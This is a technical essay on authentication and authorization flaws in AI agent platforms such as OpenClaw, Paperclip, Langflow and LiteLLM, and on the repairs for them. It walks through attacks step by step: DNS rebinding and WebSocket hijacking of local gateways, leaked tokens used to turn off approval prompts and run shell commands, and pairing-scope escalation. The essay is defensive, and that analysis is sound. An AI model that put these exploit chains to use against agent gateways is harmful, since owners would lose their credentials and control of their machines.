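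A fix can also leave the fail-open check in place. Operators of OpenMAIC, a classroom platform built on AI agents, can protect it with an access code. One advisory recommended that the software refuse requests when no code is set. In *CVE-2026-86259 lets unauth OpenMAIC callers pull cloud credentials via SSRF*, HOL, a vendor, compared the versions before and after the update and found the file containing the check unchanged. The update blocked the attack described in the advisory, but installations without an access code still accepted requests from anyone, and the instructions still described the code as optional.

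### Routes left out of the check

Paperclip is open-source software for running teams of agents. It has an authenticated mode that requires users to log in. GCVE's *GHSA-XFQJ-R5QW-8G4J* (2026) reports that several routes responded to requests without authentication even when the operator had chosen this mode.

One of these routes returned the issues, or work items, connected with an agent's run. Paperclip's developers had written a function that checks whether a caller may see a company's data, and each route had to call it. Every other route in the same file called it, but according to the advisory, "this one was missed". Nothing in the program's structure made the omission visible, because a route without the call still worked for logged-in users.

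Another unprotected route created the challenge that Paperclip's command-line program uses to log in. CraftedSignal (2026) warns that an attacker could use it to bypass authentication and possibly then run code. Other routes revealed details of the installation that could help an attacker map its internal functions. Paperclip fixed the routes in version 2026.416.0, and CraftedSignal advises adding the missing check to each affected route.

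That repair closes the known gaps, but the next developer to add a route must still remember to include the call. A related flaw from the same month suggests that such gaps recur easily. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) describes an authorization fault in Paperclip's import function that let an unauthenticated caller run code on an installation in authenticated mode with default settings.

### Public routes that accept too much

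Some routes have to work without a login. Langflow is a tool for building agent workflows, called flows, by connecting components on a screen. An owner can make a flow public so that visitors can run it without an account. Langflow therefore had a route that was designed to prepare public flows without authenticating the caller.

OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) places CVE-2026-33017 in a public Langflow route, which was meant to let strangers run a particular flow with its owner's permission. Normally the visitor said which stored flow to prepare, and Langflow loaded the owner's definition from its database. But the request also had an optional field for a flow definition, and if the visitor filled it in, Langflow used that definition instead. A flow definition can contain program code, which Langflow ran without a sandbox, so strangers could run any code they supplied.

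OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) distinguishes that flaw from an earlier one, CVE-2025-3248, which Langflow fixed by adding authentication to a route for checking code. The same fix would have defeated the purpose of the public route, because visitors to a public flow have no account to log in with. Briefly's *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* describes the "real fix" as removing the field from the public route, so that visitors can run only the stored flow. Langflow fixed CVE-2026-33017 in version 1.9.0.

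A designer can apply the same test to any public control endpoint by listing what the caller supplies and what the server already holds. A visitor needs to supply the flow's name and input text. The flow's definition, tools and permissions should come from the owner's stored copy. Even then, each run of a public flow can cost the owner money, and every visitor gets whatever access the flow's tools have.

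### Relying on what the caller writes

A platform's own components often need to call its control functions, and developers may let them skip authentication. The platform must then distinguish those components from other callers. A header or name that marks a request as "internal" is not enough, because any caller can include it, as with OpenClaw's reserved client name. A platform can instead give its components a real credential, such as a workload identity or a signature made with a key that outsiders lack.

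Text from the caller can also affect an access check in unintended ways. LiteLLM, like Bifrost, relays requests to model providers. Some of its routes are open and others are for administrators, so its access check has to determine which route a request is for. Each request also carries a Host header, which names the site the caller wants to reach. NVD's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's check took the route from the request's full web address, and that a fault in parsing the Host header could, under specific conditions, let a caller without a credential into protected management routes. LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.84.0. In general, the check should use the same path that the server uses to choose which function to run, because otherwise a caller may get permission for one route and reach another.

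An authentication bypass can make other flaws worse. LiteLLM had two routes for testing an MCP server before saving it, and both ran a command supplied by the caller. Any user's valid key was enough to call them. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes how Horizon3.ai, a security testing company, removed the need for a key by combining this flaw with an authentication bypass in Starlette, the software LiteLLM uses to handle web requests. LiteLLM's developers restricted the test routes to administrators and moved to a newer version of Starlette. Both changes were necessary, because restricting routes to certain users doesn't work if callers can bypass authentication.

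### Comparing the repairs

The most direct fix for a missing credential is for the program to refuse to start without one. The command-line version of mcp-router, which puts several MCP servers behind one address, used to listen on all interfaces and require a token only if the operator asked for one. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-81094* (2026), version 0.6.3 listens on loopback by default and will not start on any other address without a token.

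This way, the operator sees the error while changing the setup, whereas MCP Connect's warning was written to a log. The rule also requires a token only when the program is opened to a network, so someone trying it on a laptop can still start it without one. It works well for containers too. A server inside a container usually has to listen beyond the container's loopback address before the host machine can forward traffic to it, so an ordinary container installation would need a token from the start.

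Listening only on loopback is simpler, and Ruflo adopted it as part of its repair. But it does not identify callers, and it works only if operators keep the setting, which many will change as soon as they want to use the platform from another device.

Bifrost **refuses particular functions** to unauthenticated callers. This lets people keep using an installation without a password, but the developers have to find every dangerous function. Their list has grown well beyond plugins and MCP servers. Bifrost's security guide now also requires real authentication for changing a model provider's address, because Bifrost sends the provider's key to that address and a stranger could otherwise redirect the key to their own server. Between versions 2.0.0 and 2.1.0, a function the developers had overlooked left operators open to attack.

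The opposite approach is to deny by default, using one central check that every request must pass before it reaches any function. The check refuses a route unless the developers have stated who may use it. IBM's ContextForge, which also sits in front of MCP servers, moved in this direction. NewReleases' *v1.0.0-RC2* reports that when ContextForge applies token permissions, it now refuses paths that have no assigned permission. Under such a rule, users who cannot open a forgotten route complain to the developer, whereas Paperclip's forgotten route worked for everyone, so nobody had a reason to complain.

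A central check still needs exceptions, such as the login page, which users must be able to reach before they log in. Bifrost's *Setting up auth* lists a few routes that are always public. Operators can add others, including every route with a given prefix. A prefix entry also covers routes that developers later add under that prefix, so the exception can widen after an update without anyone editing it. Listing each public route in full avoids this.

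The vulnerable Langflow route was meant to be public, so only a limit on what it accepts addresses the flaw. Neither refusing to start without a token nor a central check would have prevented it. In the other cases, refusing to start would have caught the missing tokens in PraisonAI's call server and MCP Connect, and a central check that denies by default would have caught the routes Paperclip's developers forgot to protect. Changing a default in the code is weaker than either repair if the sample settings, the generator or the container image still supply the old value, as happened at PraisonAI.

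### Easy first use and its cost

Maintainers who leave authentication off usually do so deliberately. Bifrost's guide calls its open first run "intentional, zero-config UX for a fresh local instance". Codex-LB's *Dashboard auth*, from a much smaller project, gives the same reason for leaving its dashboard open at first. Someone trying a new program on their own laptop has no colleagues to keep out. A password adds a setup step before they can see whether the program is useful, and volunteers who maintain free software have to answer questions from everyone who gets stuck.

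This argument is reasonable for a program that only its owner can reach. But people move a successful trial to a server, or install the container image from the start, and the default stays in place. Synack, which sells security testing, writes about Ruflo in *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* that a simple setup is valuable but can hide dangerous assumptions about how much the software can do. An agent platform may have provider keys, a shell and access to company systems within minutes of the first start.

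An open first run can also let a stranger create the administrator account before the owner does. Bifrost allowed this until version 2.0.0-prerelease3, which began requiring a setup token that the operator must put in the settings beforehand. If no token is set, Bifrost will not create the account. Even with a token, the rest of the management interface stays open until the account exists. Bifrost also requires the token or the stored password to turn authentication back on after it has been off. Otherwise a stranger could turn it on with their own password and lock the owner out.

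Some projects limit unauthenticated access without blocking it entirely. CCS, a tool for configuring coding agents, lets people on other machines view its dashboard when authentication is off, but accepts changes only from the local machine. This prevents the worst outcomes and keeps first use easy. Read access can still do harm, depending on what the dashboard contains. In an open Bifrost dashboard, a visitor can read the settings, the logs and the virtual keys, which are the credentials Bifrost issues to applications.

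Changing a default later is harder than choosing a safe one at the start, because some users depend on the old behaviour. When an operator creates Bifrost's first administrator account, Bifrost now also requires a credential for requests to the models, unless the operator opts out. Existing installations keep their current setting so that their applications continue to work, which means some still accept requests without a credential. IBM's developers accepted more disruption with ContextForge, listing its stricter defaults as breaking changes and telling operators to review them before upgrading.

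The convenience that maintainers want to protect is mostly not having to invent and type a password, and a platform can provide that with authentication on. At its first start, it can generate a long random token and save it in a file that only the owner's account can read. The command-line program on the same machine can read the token from that file, so the owner types nothing. A browser cannot read the file, so the owner would have to paste the token in once, and someone using a container would have to copy it out first. These steps are a real inconvenience, but each new user does them only once, whereas an attacker can steal every key held in an open installation.

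## Is an endpoint safe if it listens only on the local machine?

OpenClaw, Ruflo and mcp-router all listen on loopback by default, and mcp-router requires no token when it does. The reasoning is that only programs on the same machine can connect to 127.0.0.1, and that the owner trusts those programs. A web browser breaks this reasoning because it runs code from every site the owner visits. That code runs on the owner's machine, so if it connects to 127.0.0.1, the gateway receives the same source address as it does from the owner's command-line program.

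### What a browser lets a page do

Browsers restrict these scripts through the *same-origin policy*, which lets a script read responses only from its own page's origin, unless the other server gives permission. A page's *origin* is the combination of its scheme (http or https), host name and port. The policy stops a page on a news site from reading the owner's webmail, for example. However, a script can still send some simple requests to another origin, and these may change something there even if the script can't read the reply.

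The same-origin policy does not cover WebSockets. A page from any site can open a WebSocket to a local port, and if the server accepts the connection, the page's script can send and read messages. The browser sends the page's origin in the Origin header, which the script cannot alter, but leaves the server to decide whether to accept the connection. A server that ignores this header accepts connections from any site.

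An attacker can also use *DNS rebinding* to get around the same-origin policy for ordinary web requests. DNS translates host names into network addresses, and a domain's owner chooses the addresses for its names. When a victim opens the attacker's page, the page's host name points to the attacker's server. Later, the attacker points the same name to 127.0.0.1. Because the same-origin policy compares names rather than addresses, the browser then treats the local service as part of the attacker's site and lets the page's script read the service's replies.

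*Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis (van Ieperen, 2026), describes two cases of this technique, one from 2017 in the file-sharing program Transmission and a more recent one in MCP Inspector, a tool for debugging MCP servers. In both, a web page could run code on the victim's machine.

A rebound request can be recognized by its Host header, which still contains the attacker's domain instead of the "localhost" or 127.0.0.1 in the owner's own requests.

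### Guessing the password from a web page: CVE-2026-32025

In February 2026, Oasis Security, which sells software for managing agents' access, reported that a web page could take over an OpenClaw gateway that listened only on loopback and had a password (*OpenClaw Vulnerability*, 2026). In the reported attack, a script on the page connects to the gateway over a WebSocket, guesses the password and registers itself as a new device, which the gateway approves without user confirmation. The script then has administrator permissions, so it can instruct the agent, read the settings and logs, and run commands on paired devices.

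OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) traces the flaw to three behaviours:

- The gateway did not check the Origin header for some client IDs, and a client states its own ID.
- It did not limit failed password attempts from loopback. Oasis Security adds that it did not log them either, and measured hundreds of guesses per second from a browser.
- It silently approved new local devices, including ones in a browser.

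Each of these is convenient for an owner who uses the command-line program on their own laptop. Together they let a web page guess as many times as it needed and then stay registered.

The attack worked only if the gateway used a password and the script could guess it, although Oasis Security wrote in its summary that any website could take control of the agent. OSV therefore calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". A page could still connect to a gateway that used a long random token, but it had no realistic chance of guessing the token. Such a flaw is also hard to classify. OSV lists it as a network attack with a score of 7.5 under one version of the CVSS severity scale, and as a local attack with a score of 5.7 under a newer version.

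OpenClaw's developers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within a day of the report. The gateway now checks the origin of every direct browser connection, limits failed attempts from browsers even on loopback, and no longer silently approves browser clients other than its own web interface. The origin check alone would have stopped the attack that Oasis Security demonstrated. The other two changes matter if an attacker runs a script at an origin the gateway accepts.

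### A link that leaked the gateway token: CVE-2026-25253

A long token would not have helped against a flaw that OpenClaw's developers had fixed about four weeks earlier. OpenClaw's web interface can connect to different gateways, and it used to accept a gateway's address from the link that opened it. According to GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), the interface connected to that address without validating it and sent the stored token as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could therefore get the token of anyone who had logged in to the interface and then clicked a malicious link.

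If the gateway listened only on loopback, the attacker could not use the stolen token from their own machine. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains how a second fault let the attacker use it anyway. The gateway did not check the Origin header, so a page in the victim's browser could connect to it locally and present the token.

depthfirst, which sells software for finding such flaws, did not need to break OpenClaw's sandbox. The token carried the scopes for administration and approvals, so a caller could use the ordinary control methods to turn off confirmation prompts and make commands run directly on the machine. A sandbox gives little protection against someone who can change its settings.

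GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8 and lists 2026.1.29 as the first fixed version. The web interface now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. depthfirst advises owners to replace any token that may have leaked, because a thief could still use it after the update. The confirmation stopped the leak, but in versions up to 2026.2.24 the gateway still skipped the Origin check for some client IDs, which is how Oasis Security's page got in.

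### Every local request an administrator: Paperclip

Paperclip's default mode for developers, called "local_trusted", listened on loopback and treated every request as coming from the administrator, so a web page needed no password or token. The same-origin policy still limited what the page could do through Paperclip's web interface, but DNS rebinding removed that limit.

Layani demonstrated the attack for Oasis Security in *Breaking the Paperclip*, using a host name with two addresses, the attacker's server and 127.0.0.1. When the server stopped responding, the browser tried 127.0.0.1 and reached Paperclip. The requests arrived with the attacker's domain in the Host header, but Paperclip accepted any host name in this mode.

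The page could then import a bundle of agents and start one whose settings specified a command, which ran with the developer's privileges. Paperclip offers this function intentionally, so the flaw was in who could reach it.

The flaw's identifiers are GHSA-x8hx-rhr2-9rf7 and CVE-2026-77087 (NVD, *CVE-2026-77087 Detail*). *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a CVSS score of 9.6. That is well above the score for OpenClaw's password flaw, which attackers could exploit only if they guessed correctly.

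Version 0.3.1 rejects requests with an unexpected host name. Paperclip's developers also restricted the kinds of agent that some imports can contain, and Paperclip can now hold imported agents for approval. According to Layani, the host name check is the main fix and does not add a credential, so any program on the machine that sends an acceptable host name would still count as the administrator.

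Other developers have made the same assumption. The coding agent Cline accepted WebSocket connections to its local server without checking their origin, according to Layani in TechNadu's *How a Cline Vulnerability Exposed a Growing AI Agent Security Gap*. The official Ruby library for building MCP servers did not check the Host or Origin header to protect against DNS rebinding, a flaw GCVE listed in July 2026.

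### What each defence stops

The table applies to a gateway that listens on loopback and takes its control calls over a WebSocket, as OpenClaw's does.

| Defence | Page on another site | DNS rebinding | Page with a stolen token | Program under another user account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the Origin header against a fixed list | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Check the Host header against a fixed list | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
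| Require a long random token | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | Stops it if the token file is private |
| Have a person approve each new device | Stops it until approval | Stops it until approval | Stops it until approval | Stops it until approval |
| Use a Unix socket with file permissions | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

**Origin and Host checks** work against web pages because the browser writes these headers. Any other program can set them to any value, so the checks cannot replace a credential. A platform that also accepts control calls as ordinary web requests needs the Host check as well, because browsers leave the Origin header out of some requests. It should also ensure that requests meant only to fetch data never change anything.

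The origin check has to require an exact match. van Ieperen describes ASUS driver software that only checked whether the origin contained the company's site name, so an attacker could pass with a longer domain that included it. Checking that the Origin and Host headers match each other is not enough, because in a rebinding attack both contain the attacker's domain. OpenClaw has an optional setting that falls back on the Host header when checking origins. Its *Network exposure* page classes the setting as dangerous, and the security audit reports it when it is on.

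An origin check also accepts requests from any script that the trusted site serves. OpenClaw's gateway can serve small web pages that agents write, and these may contain scripts. OpenClaw tells operators to treat such pages as untrusted and not to let them share an origin with privileged pages. Otherwise, a script written by a misled agent would look like part of the control interface.

A token is useful even on loopback. Browsers keep each origin's data separate, so a rebound page, which has the attacker's origin, cannot read a token stored by the real web interface. Requiring a token would therefore have stopped the attack on Paperclip. OpenClaw now requires authentication by default, and its setup program generates a token even for a gateway on loopback. The gateway will not start with a blank token or an example value from its documentation. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway*,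 an operator can still turn authentication off for a trusted local installation, although the setup program does not offer that choice.

**Approval of new devices** protects against a stolen token only if a person actually reviews the request. OpenClaw still silently approves most local devices and their later requests for more permissions. OpenClaw's *Node pairing* excludes browsers from this, but counts any other connection from a loopback address as local, including one forwarded from another computer over SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. The justification is that a person who can log in over SSH can usually read the gateway's token anyway. However, some SSH keys allow forwarding but no login, and several people may share one Mac. For these cases, operators can set OpenClaw to require approval for every device.

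A proxy on the same machine causes a similar problem, because requests from the internet reach the gateway from a loopback address. OpenClaw does not treat a request as local if it carries the headers that proxies normally add. With token or password authentication, it also rejects requests from a local proxy that the operator has not listed in the settings.

**A Unix socket** is a connection point that appears as a file instead of a network port. Web pages can't open one, so they can't use WebSocket connections or rebinding to reach a service that listens only there. On Linux, a program needs write permission on the socket file to connect, and the server can get the caller's user account from the operating system without storing a secret.

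But the owner's browser cannot open the socket either, so OpenClaw's web interface needs a port. A paired phone also needs one. A platform could still offer its most powerful functions only through a socket and leave the rest on the port, but owners would then have to use the command line for some changes.

### How far browsers now restrict local access

Browser makers have begun to restrict this route. WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft web standard edited at Google, sorts addresses into public, local and loopback. When a page from a public address tries to reach a local or loopback one, the browser asks the user for permission.

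Chrome introduced the prompt in version 142, according to Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment*. According to Chromium's *Intent to Ship*, the prompt was due to cover WebSockets from Chrome 147 on desktop computers and Android, but not in Android WebView, the component that apps use to display web pages. Chrome 147 was the current version by April 2026. Visualware, whose network tests were affected by the change, notes that it also applies to Edge, Brave and Opera. Chrome users did not yet have this protection for WebSockets when Oasis Security published its OpenClaw findings in February 2026.

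Firefox followed in the summer. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) announced the permission requirement, and CyberInsider reports that Firefox 153 turned it on by default for desktop users. Firefox 154 extended it to WebSockets. Safari did not enforce the restrictions in the spring of 2026, according to Visualware, but van Ieperen reports that Apple had said it intended to support the standard.

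The browser checks the address it has connected to, so giving 127.0.0.1 a public-looking name does not avoid the prompt. Rebinding is also harder because a rebound page must use the same scheme as the local service, which is usually unencrypted HTTP. MDN's *Local network access* explains that local requests from unencrypted pages fail without a prompt.

The prompt would not have stopped the token leak in CVE-2026-25253. Chrome does not apply the restriction when a user follows a link to a local page in the main window, so the malicious link would still have opened OpenClaw's web interface. The interface would then have sent the token from a loopback page to a public server, and the standard does not restrict connections in that direction. The prompt would have appeared only when the attacker's page tried to connect to the gateway.

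Users can also give permission without understanding the request. Van Ieperen examined 45,000 websites and found many that contacted local addresses, mostly to detect bots, to reach an installed application, or because of developers' mistakes. Someone who often sees the prompt on harmless sites may start to accept it automatically. The thesis also presents a way to send information past the prompt, but the method works in only one direction and needs a cooperating program on the device, so a web page could not use it to operate a gateway.

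Local services still need their own checks, because a developer cannot know which browser an owner uses or how the owner will answer a prompt. The standard also exempts pages served from loopback, such as those from another program on the same machine.

### What loopback still protects against

Listening on loopback keeps a service out of reach of ordinary network scanning. An attacker who scans the internet for open ports can find an exposed Ruflo bridge and call it at any time. To attack a loopback service through a browser, the attacker needs the owner to open a particular page or link while the service is running. This is not a high barrier, because people open a lot of pages.

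All the user accounts on a machine share its loopback address, so on a shared server, another person's program can connect to the gateway's port just as the owner's can. Requiring a token stored in a private file keeps that program out, and so does restricting the permissions on a Unix socket.

None of the defences in the table reliably distinguishes the owner's tools from a hostile program running under the owner's account. Without connecting to the gateway, such a program can read the token file and edit the settings file, which OpenClaw reloads automatically. OpenClaw places its trust boundary around the user account on the machine, so the program counts as trusted. An owner should run untrusted software under a separate user account, in a virtual machine or on another computer.

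## What may a caller change once its identity is known?

After authenticating a caller, a gateway must decide what that caller may do. The owner of a paired phone may want to read messages and answer approval requests from it, but a thief who takes it should not be able to install a plugin. Platforms usually control access to each function separately, comparing the permission it requires with those the caller holds. OpenClaw calls these permissions *scopes* and attaches them to a credential or a connection.

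### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for computers that several people share. Two of them underlie most access control today. *Least privilege* means every user and program works with only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and shortens any later investigation, because fewer programs could have misused a given permission. *Complete mediation* means the system checks every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance.

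A gateway that checked its callers only when they connected would break the second principle. A WebSocket can stay open for days, and an administrator may revoke the caller's permissions during that time. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and required them to update that result whenever someone's authority changes. OpenClaw lets teams assign people to named roles. When an administrator changes a person's role, the gateway closes that person's connections, and the new permissions apply when the person reconnects.

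Permissions are harder to reason about when users can change them. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could read a file. Answering that requires checking whether O'Hara is on the file's list of readers, and also whether O'Hara could edit that list or the rule about who may edit it. The same problem arises on an agent platform when a caller cannot change settings but can approve a device that can.

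### OpenClaw's scopes

OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists ten scopes, and five of them cover most of the control plane:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| read | Viewing status, logs, lists and sessions |
| write | Sending messages to agents, invoking tools and relaying ordinary commands to nodes; includes read |
| pairing | Approving, rejecting and removing devices, and replacing or revoking their tokens |
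| approvals | Handling approval requests for shell commands and plugins |
| admin | Changing settings, installing updates and handling high-risk approvals; includes every other scope |

The remaining five are narrower and cover viewing sessions, working in one's own sessions, answering agents' questions, holding voice conversations and reading the credentials for voice features.

A person with the approvals scope can let one pending command run, but needs the admin scope to change the policy that decides which commands require approval. Plugins can add methods to the gateway and set the scope each one requires, but OpenClaw always requires admin for method names reserved for settings, approval policy, setup and updates.

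A method's scope is only OpenClaw's first check, because one method can do both harmless and dangerous things. Relaying a command to a node requires the write scope, or admin if the command uses the node's browser or lists its folders. A caller with write can delete an archived session but not an active one. Sending a chat message requires write, and also admin if the message contains a command that changes the settings.

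The gateway cannot decide these cases from the method's name, so some code has to check the contents of the request. OpenClaw does this centrally for some methods, before the function starts. For others, the function does the check itself, which a developer can forget to write, as with Paperclip's routes.

### Approving a new device

Suppose a small company runs a gateway behind its login proxy. The administrator has given Dana's login the read and pairing scopes so that she can help colleagues connect their devices. Three requests are waiting:

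1. A laptop wants to connect as an operator with read. Dana's pairing scope lets her call the approval function, which compares the scopes the laptop wants with the scopes she holds. She holds read, so the approval succeeds.
2. A tablet wants read and write. Dana does not hold write, so the gateway refuses her approval, and the tablet has to wait for someone who does.
3. A Mac wants to join as a node. OpenClaw requires admin for approving any role other than operator, so Dana cannot approve this one either.

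In the first two cases, the approval succeeds only if the approver holds every requested scope, either directly or through another scope that includes it. An approver with the pairing and write scopes could therefore grant read, and an administrator can grant anything.

Without the comparison, Dana could use her pairing scope to approve a second device of her own with admin scope, then reconnect from it as an admin. OpenClaw had this flaw until version 2026.3.22. In that version, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30535* (2026), OpenClaw's developers began passing the approver's scopes to the approval function and rejecting requests that exceeded them.

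A paired device that asks for more scopes creates a new pending request instead of getting them automatically. Approving the commands that a node offers is a separate decision. It requires only the pairing scope if the node offers no commands, pairing and write for ordinary commands, and pairing and admin if the node can run shell commands.

The subset rule prevents approvers from granting more authority than they have, but they can still grant their existing authority to other devices. Someone who took over Dana's session could approve their own device for read access, and that device might keep working after Dana's access ended. An administrator who revokes an approver's access should therefore also review the devices that person approved.

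### Clients that declared their own scopes: CVE-2026-22172

When an OpenClaw client connects, it requests the scopes it wants. In two flaws from early 2026, the gateway granted those scopes simply because the client had requested them.

GitHub's *OpenClaw unpaired device identity can bypass operator pairing and self-assign operator scopes* (2026) describes GHSA-553v-f69r-656j, a vulnerability in versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24. A client with the gateway's shared token or password could present a device identity it had generated itself and request admin scopes. The client's signature was valid because it held the matching key, and the gateway granted the scopes even though nobody had approved the device. Version 2026.2.25 requires pairing before such a device can connect as an operator, apart from some existing exceptions for the web interface.

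CVE-2026-22172, mentioned earlier, let some backend connections keep the scopes they had declared. These clients presented the shared secret but no device, so the pairing fix did not cover them. NVD's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026) classifies the flaw as missing authorization, which fits because the gateway authenticated the secret but did not check what its holder was allowed to do.

According to GitHub's advisory for this flaw, *OpenClaw* (2026), version 2026.3.12 clears the declared scopes. OpenClaw's developers also added automated tests for clients without a device, so that later changes are less likely to reintroduce the flaw, according to the same advisory.

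A more general protection is for the server to start every connection with no scopes and add only those it can trace to its own records. OpenClaw now does roughly this for users whom a trusted proxy or Tailscale has identified:

granted scopes = (device approval ∪ user grant) ∩ request limit ∩ role limit

The symbol ∪ combines two sets of scopes, and ∩ keeps only what both sets allow. The device approval comes from the pairing record, and the user grant and role limit come from the gateway's settings. The request limit comes from an optional header. If a user's grant is write and the caller requests read in the header, the connection gets read. An empty header leaves the connection with no scopes, while a missing header imposes no limit. The header can't add scopes, but clients can use it to request fewer than they are entitled to, which supports least privilege.

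### Importing what a user could not create: CVE-2026-41679

Paperclip groups agents into "companies". In its authenticated mode, only an instance administrator, who controls the whole installation, may create a company. Layani describes how a stranger could create one through registration, a command-line login and an import.

By default, anyone who could reach a Paperclip server could register an account without verifying an email address. A new user could then request a lasting key for Paperclip's command-line program and approve the request themselves, because Paperclip required only that the approver be signed in. The key carried what Paperclip calls board-level access, which was less than an administrator's.

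Board-level access was enough, however, to use Paperclip's import function, which loads a company from a bundle of files. Paperclip checked only for that access, even when the import created a new company. The bundle could include an agent that runs a command chosen by the stranger, as in the DNS rebinding attack. Paperclip made the importing user a member of the new company, and members may start its agents, so the stranger could run commands with the permissions of the Paperclip server.

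In Paperclip, an import also installs something that can run, but the developers had treated it as only a data transfer. A well-formed bundle can specify any command, so checking the bundle for malformed content would not have helped.

Paperclip's developers fixed the flaw by applying the same check to the import and its preview. Importing into a new company now requires an instance administrator, as creating a company does, and importing into an existing company requires access to that company. GitHub's *paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026) lists 2026.410.0 as the first safe version, while Layani and Mascellino give 2026.416.0, so the later version is the safer minimum.

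Layani and the GitHub advisory also differ on the root cause. Layani identifies it as the mismatch between importing and creating. The advisory puts more weight on how easily a stranger could get a lasting key, because the holder could wait for the next missing check. It recommended closing registration by default, verifying email addresses and preventing users from approving their own requests. Paperclip's developers kept registration open because their onboarding process depends on it.

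Six days after the advisory was published, GitLab's *Paperclip* (2026) reported another flaw that supported the advisory's concern. A newly registered user could create a key for any agent in any company, because the functions for managing agent keys checked for board-level access but not for membership of the agent's company. The earlier patch had not changed these functions. Version 2026.416.0 fixed this flaw too.

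### Who may approve a request

The Paperclip case suggests that whoever requests a permission should not also approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder call the underlying principle *separation of privilege*. A lock that needs two keys is stronger than a lock that needs one because different people can hold the keys, so no single deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

Comparing the two account names would not have ensured that the requester and approver were different people in Paperclip, because open registration meant a stranger could have made the request from one account and approved it from another. Separation works only if the approver needs some authority that the requester cannot give themselves, such as an administrator's permission or membership that an existing user has to confirm.

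A strict ban also causes trouble for honest users. Someone who runs a platform alone has nobody else to ask, and a person who sets up a command-line program normally approves its login from their own browser. Approving one's own request is reasonable if the program receives no more access than the person already has. OpenClaw's subset rule allows this and sends requests for broader scopes to someone who holds those scopes.

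A lasting key still needs more caution than the browser session that approved it. An attacker who controls a session for ten minutes can use it to create a key that works for months, even though the key has the same permissions as the session. A platform can reduce this risk by asking for the password again before it issues the key, or by giving the key an expiry date.

### Every route to the same effect

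Paperclip's developers protected one way to create a company and overlooked another. OpenClaw's developers had a similar problem with pairing. In the spring of 2026 they repaired several routes by which a caller could gain or grant more authority than its scopes allowed:

- Replacing a device's token could produce a token with more scopes than the caller had. NVD's *CVE-2026-32922* lists versions before 2026.3.11 as affected, and notes that an attacker could go on to run commands on connected nodes.
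- Approving a device had the flaw in the Dana example until version 2026.3.22.
- Approving a device through a chat command reopened the same flaw, CVE-2026-33579, according to another advisory, GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026). Version 2026.3.28 fixed it.
- Approving a node required write when it should have required pairing, plus admin for nodes that can run commands. GitHub's *OpenClaw node.pair.approve placed in operator.write scope instead of operator.pairing* lists 2026.4.8 as the repaired version.

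OpenClaw's central approval function could already compare the caller's scopes with the requested ones, but the chat command called it without passing the caller's scopes, and the function approved the request anyway. If the function had refused whenever those scopes were missing, the command would have failed for everyone, and a developer would probably have noticed at once.

Chat also let callers bypass other checks. GitLab describes a chat command for editing an allowlist that could write to the settings without the admin check that similar commands required. In versions before 2026.5.18, a message from a client with limited scopes could inherit a route to an outside chat service. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) explains that the gateway could then evaluate a command in that message as if it had come from that service, bypassing the admin and approval checks.

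To find such gaps, a developer can pick an effect and list every operation that could produce it. For "someone gains admin", the list would include pairing a device, replacing a token, repairing a broken pairing, assigning a role and editing the settings file. For "a new agent can run commands", it would include creating, importing or copying an agent and restoring a backup. The check then belongs in the code that makes the change, and every route has to pass the caller's identity to that code. Layani likewise concludes from Paperclip that equivalent operations should share one authorization policy.

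The gateway needs to check permission for each action, even if the interface hides the buttons a caller may not use. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, lets several people share a session. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026), a person who has lost access to a session may briefly still see it as available. If they try to use it, the gateway rejects the action, so the outdated display is only a nuisance.

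### What OpenClaw's scopes do not limit

OpenClaw treats anyone who has the gateway's shared token or password as a trusted operator. On the HTTP routes for invoking tools, reading session histories and accepting requests in OpenAI's format, it therefore gives such a caller the full default set of operator scopes, even if the caller asked for fewer.

If an operator's monitoring script uses the shared token and requests only read, that limit has no effect on these HTTP routes, and anyone who steals the token from the script gets full operator access. The fix for CVE-2026-22172 does not help, because it applies to WebSocket connections. GitLab's advisory on the inherited chat routes explicitly excludes the HTTP routes because OpenClaw documents them as giving full operator access. An operator who wants a script to have only read should identify it in a way that supports narrower scopes, such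 as through a trusted proxy.

The HTTP routes offer only some control functions, and a platform can limit what they reach even when the caller has full scopes. OpenClaw's route for invoking tools once let any authenticated caller start agent sessions or send instructions to existing ones. GitLab's advisory *OpenClaw* (2026) attributes this flaw to the lack of a default block on high-risk session tools and lists 2026.2.14 as the fixed version.

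OpenClaw's scopes offer limited protection however a caller connects. OpenClaw describes them as a guardrail among people who trust each other, and does not intend them to protect hostile users from one another. The write scope lets a caller invoke tools across the whole gateway, not just in their own sessions, and the read scope includes diagnostic records about other people's runs. A caller with the write scope can also ask an agent to act for them, so if that agent can edit the settings file, the caller may not need the admin scope.

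### Separate gateways or finer permissions

OpenClaw treats a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other, as one trust boundary. It recommends that people who do not trust each other use separate gateways with separate credentials, ideally under different user accounts or on different machines.

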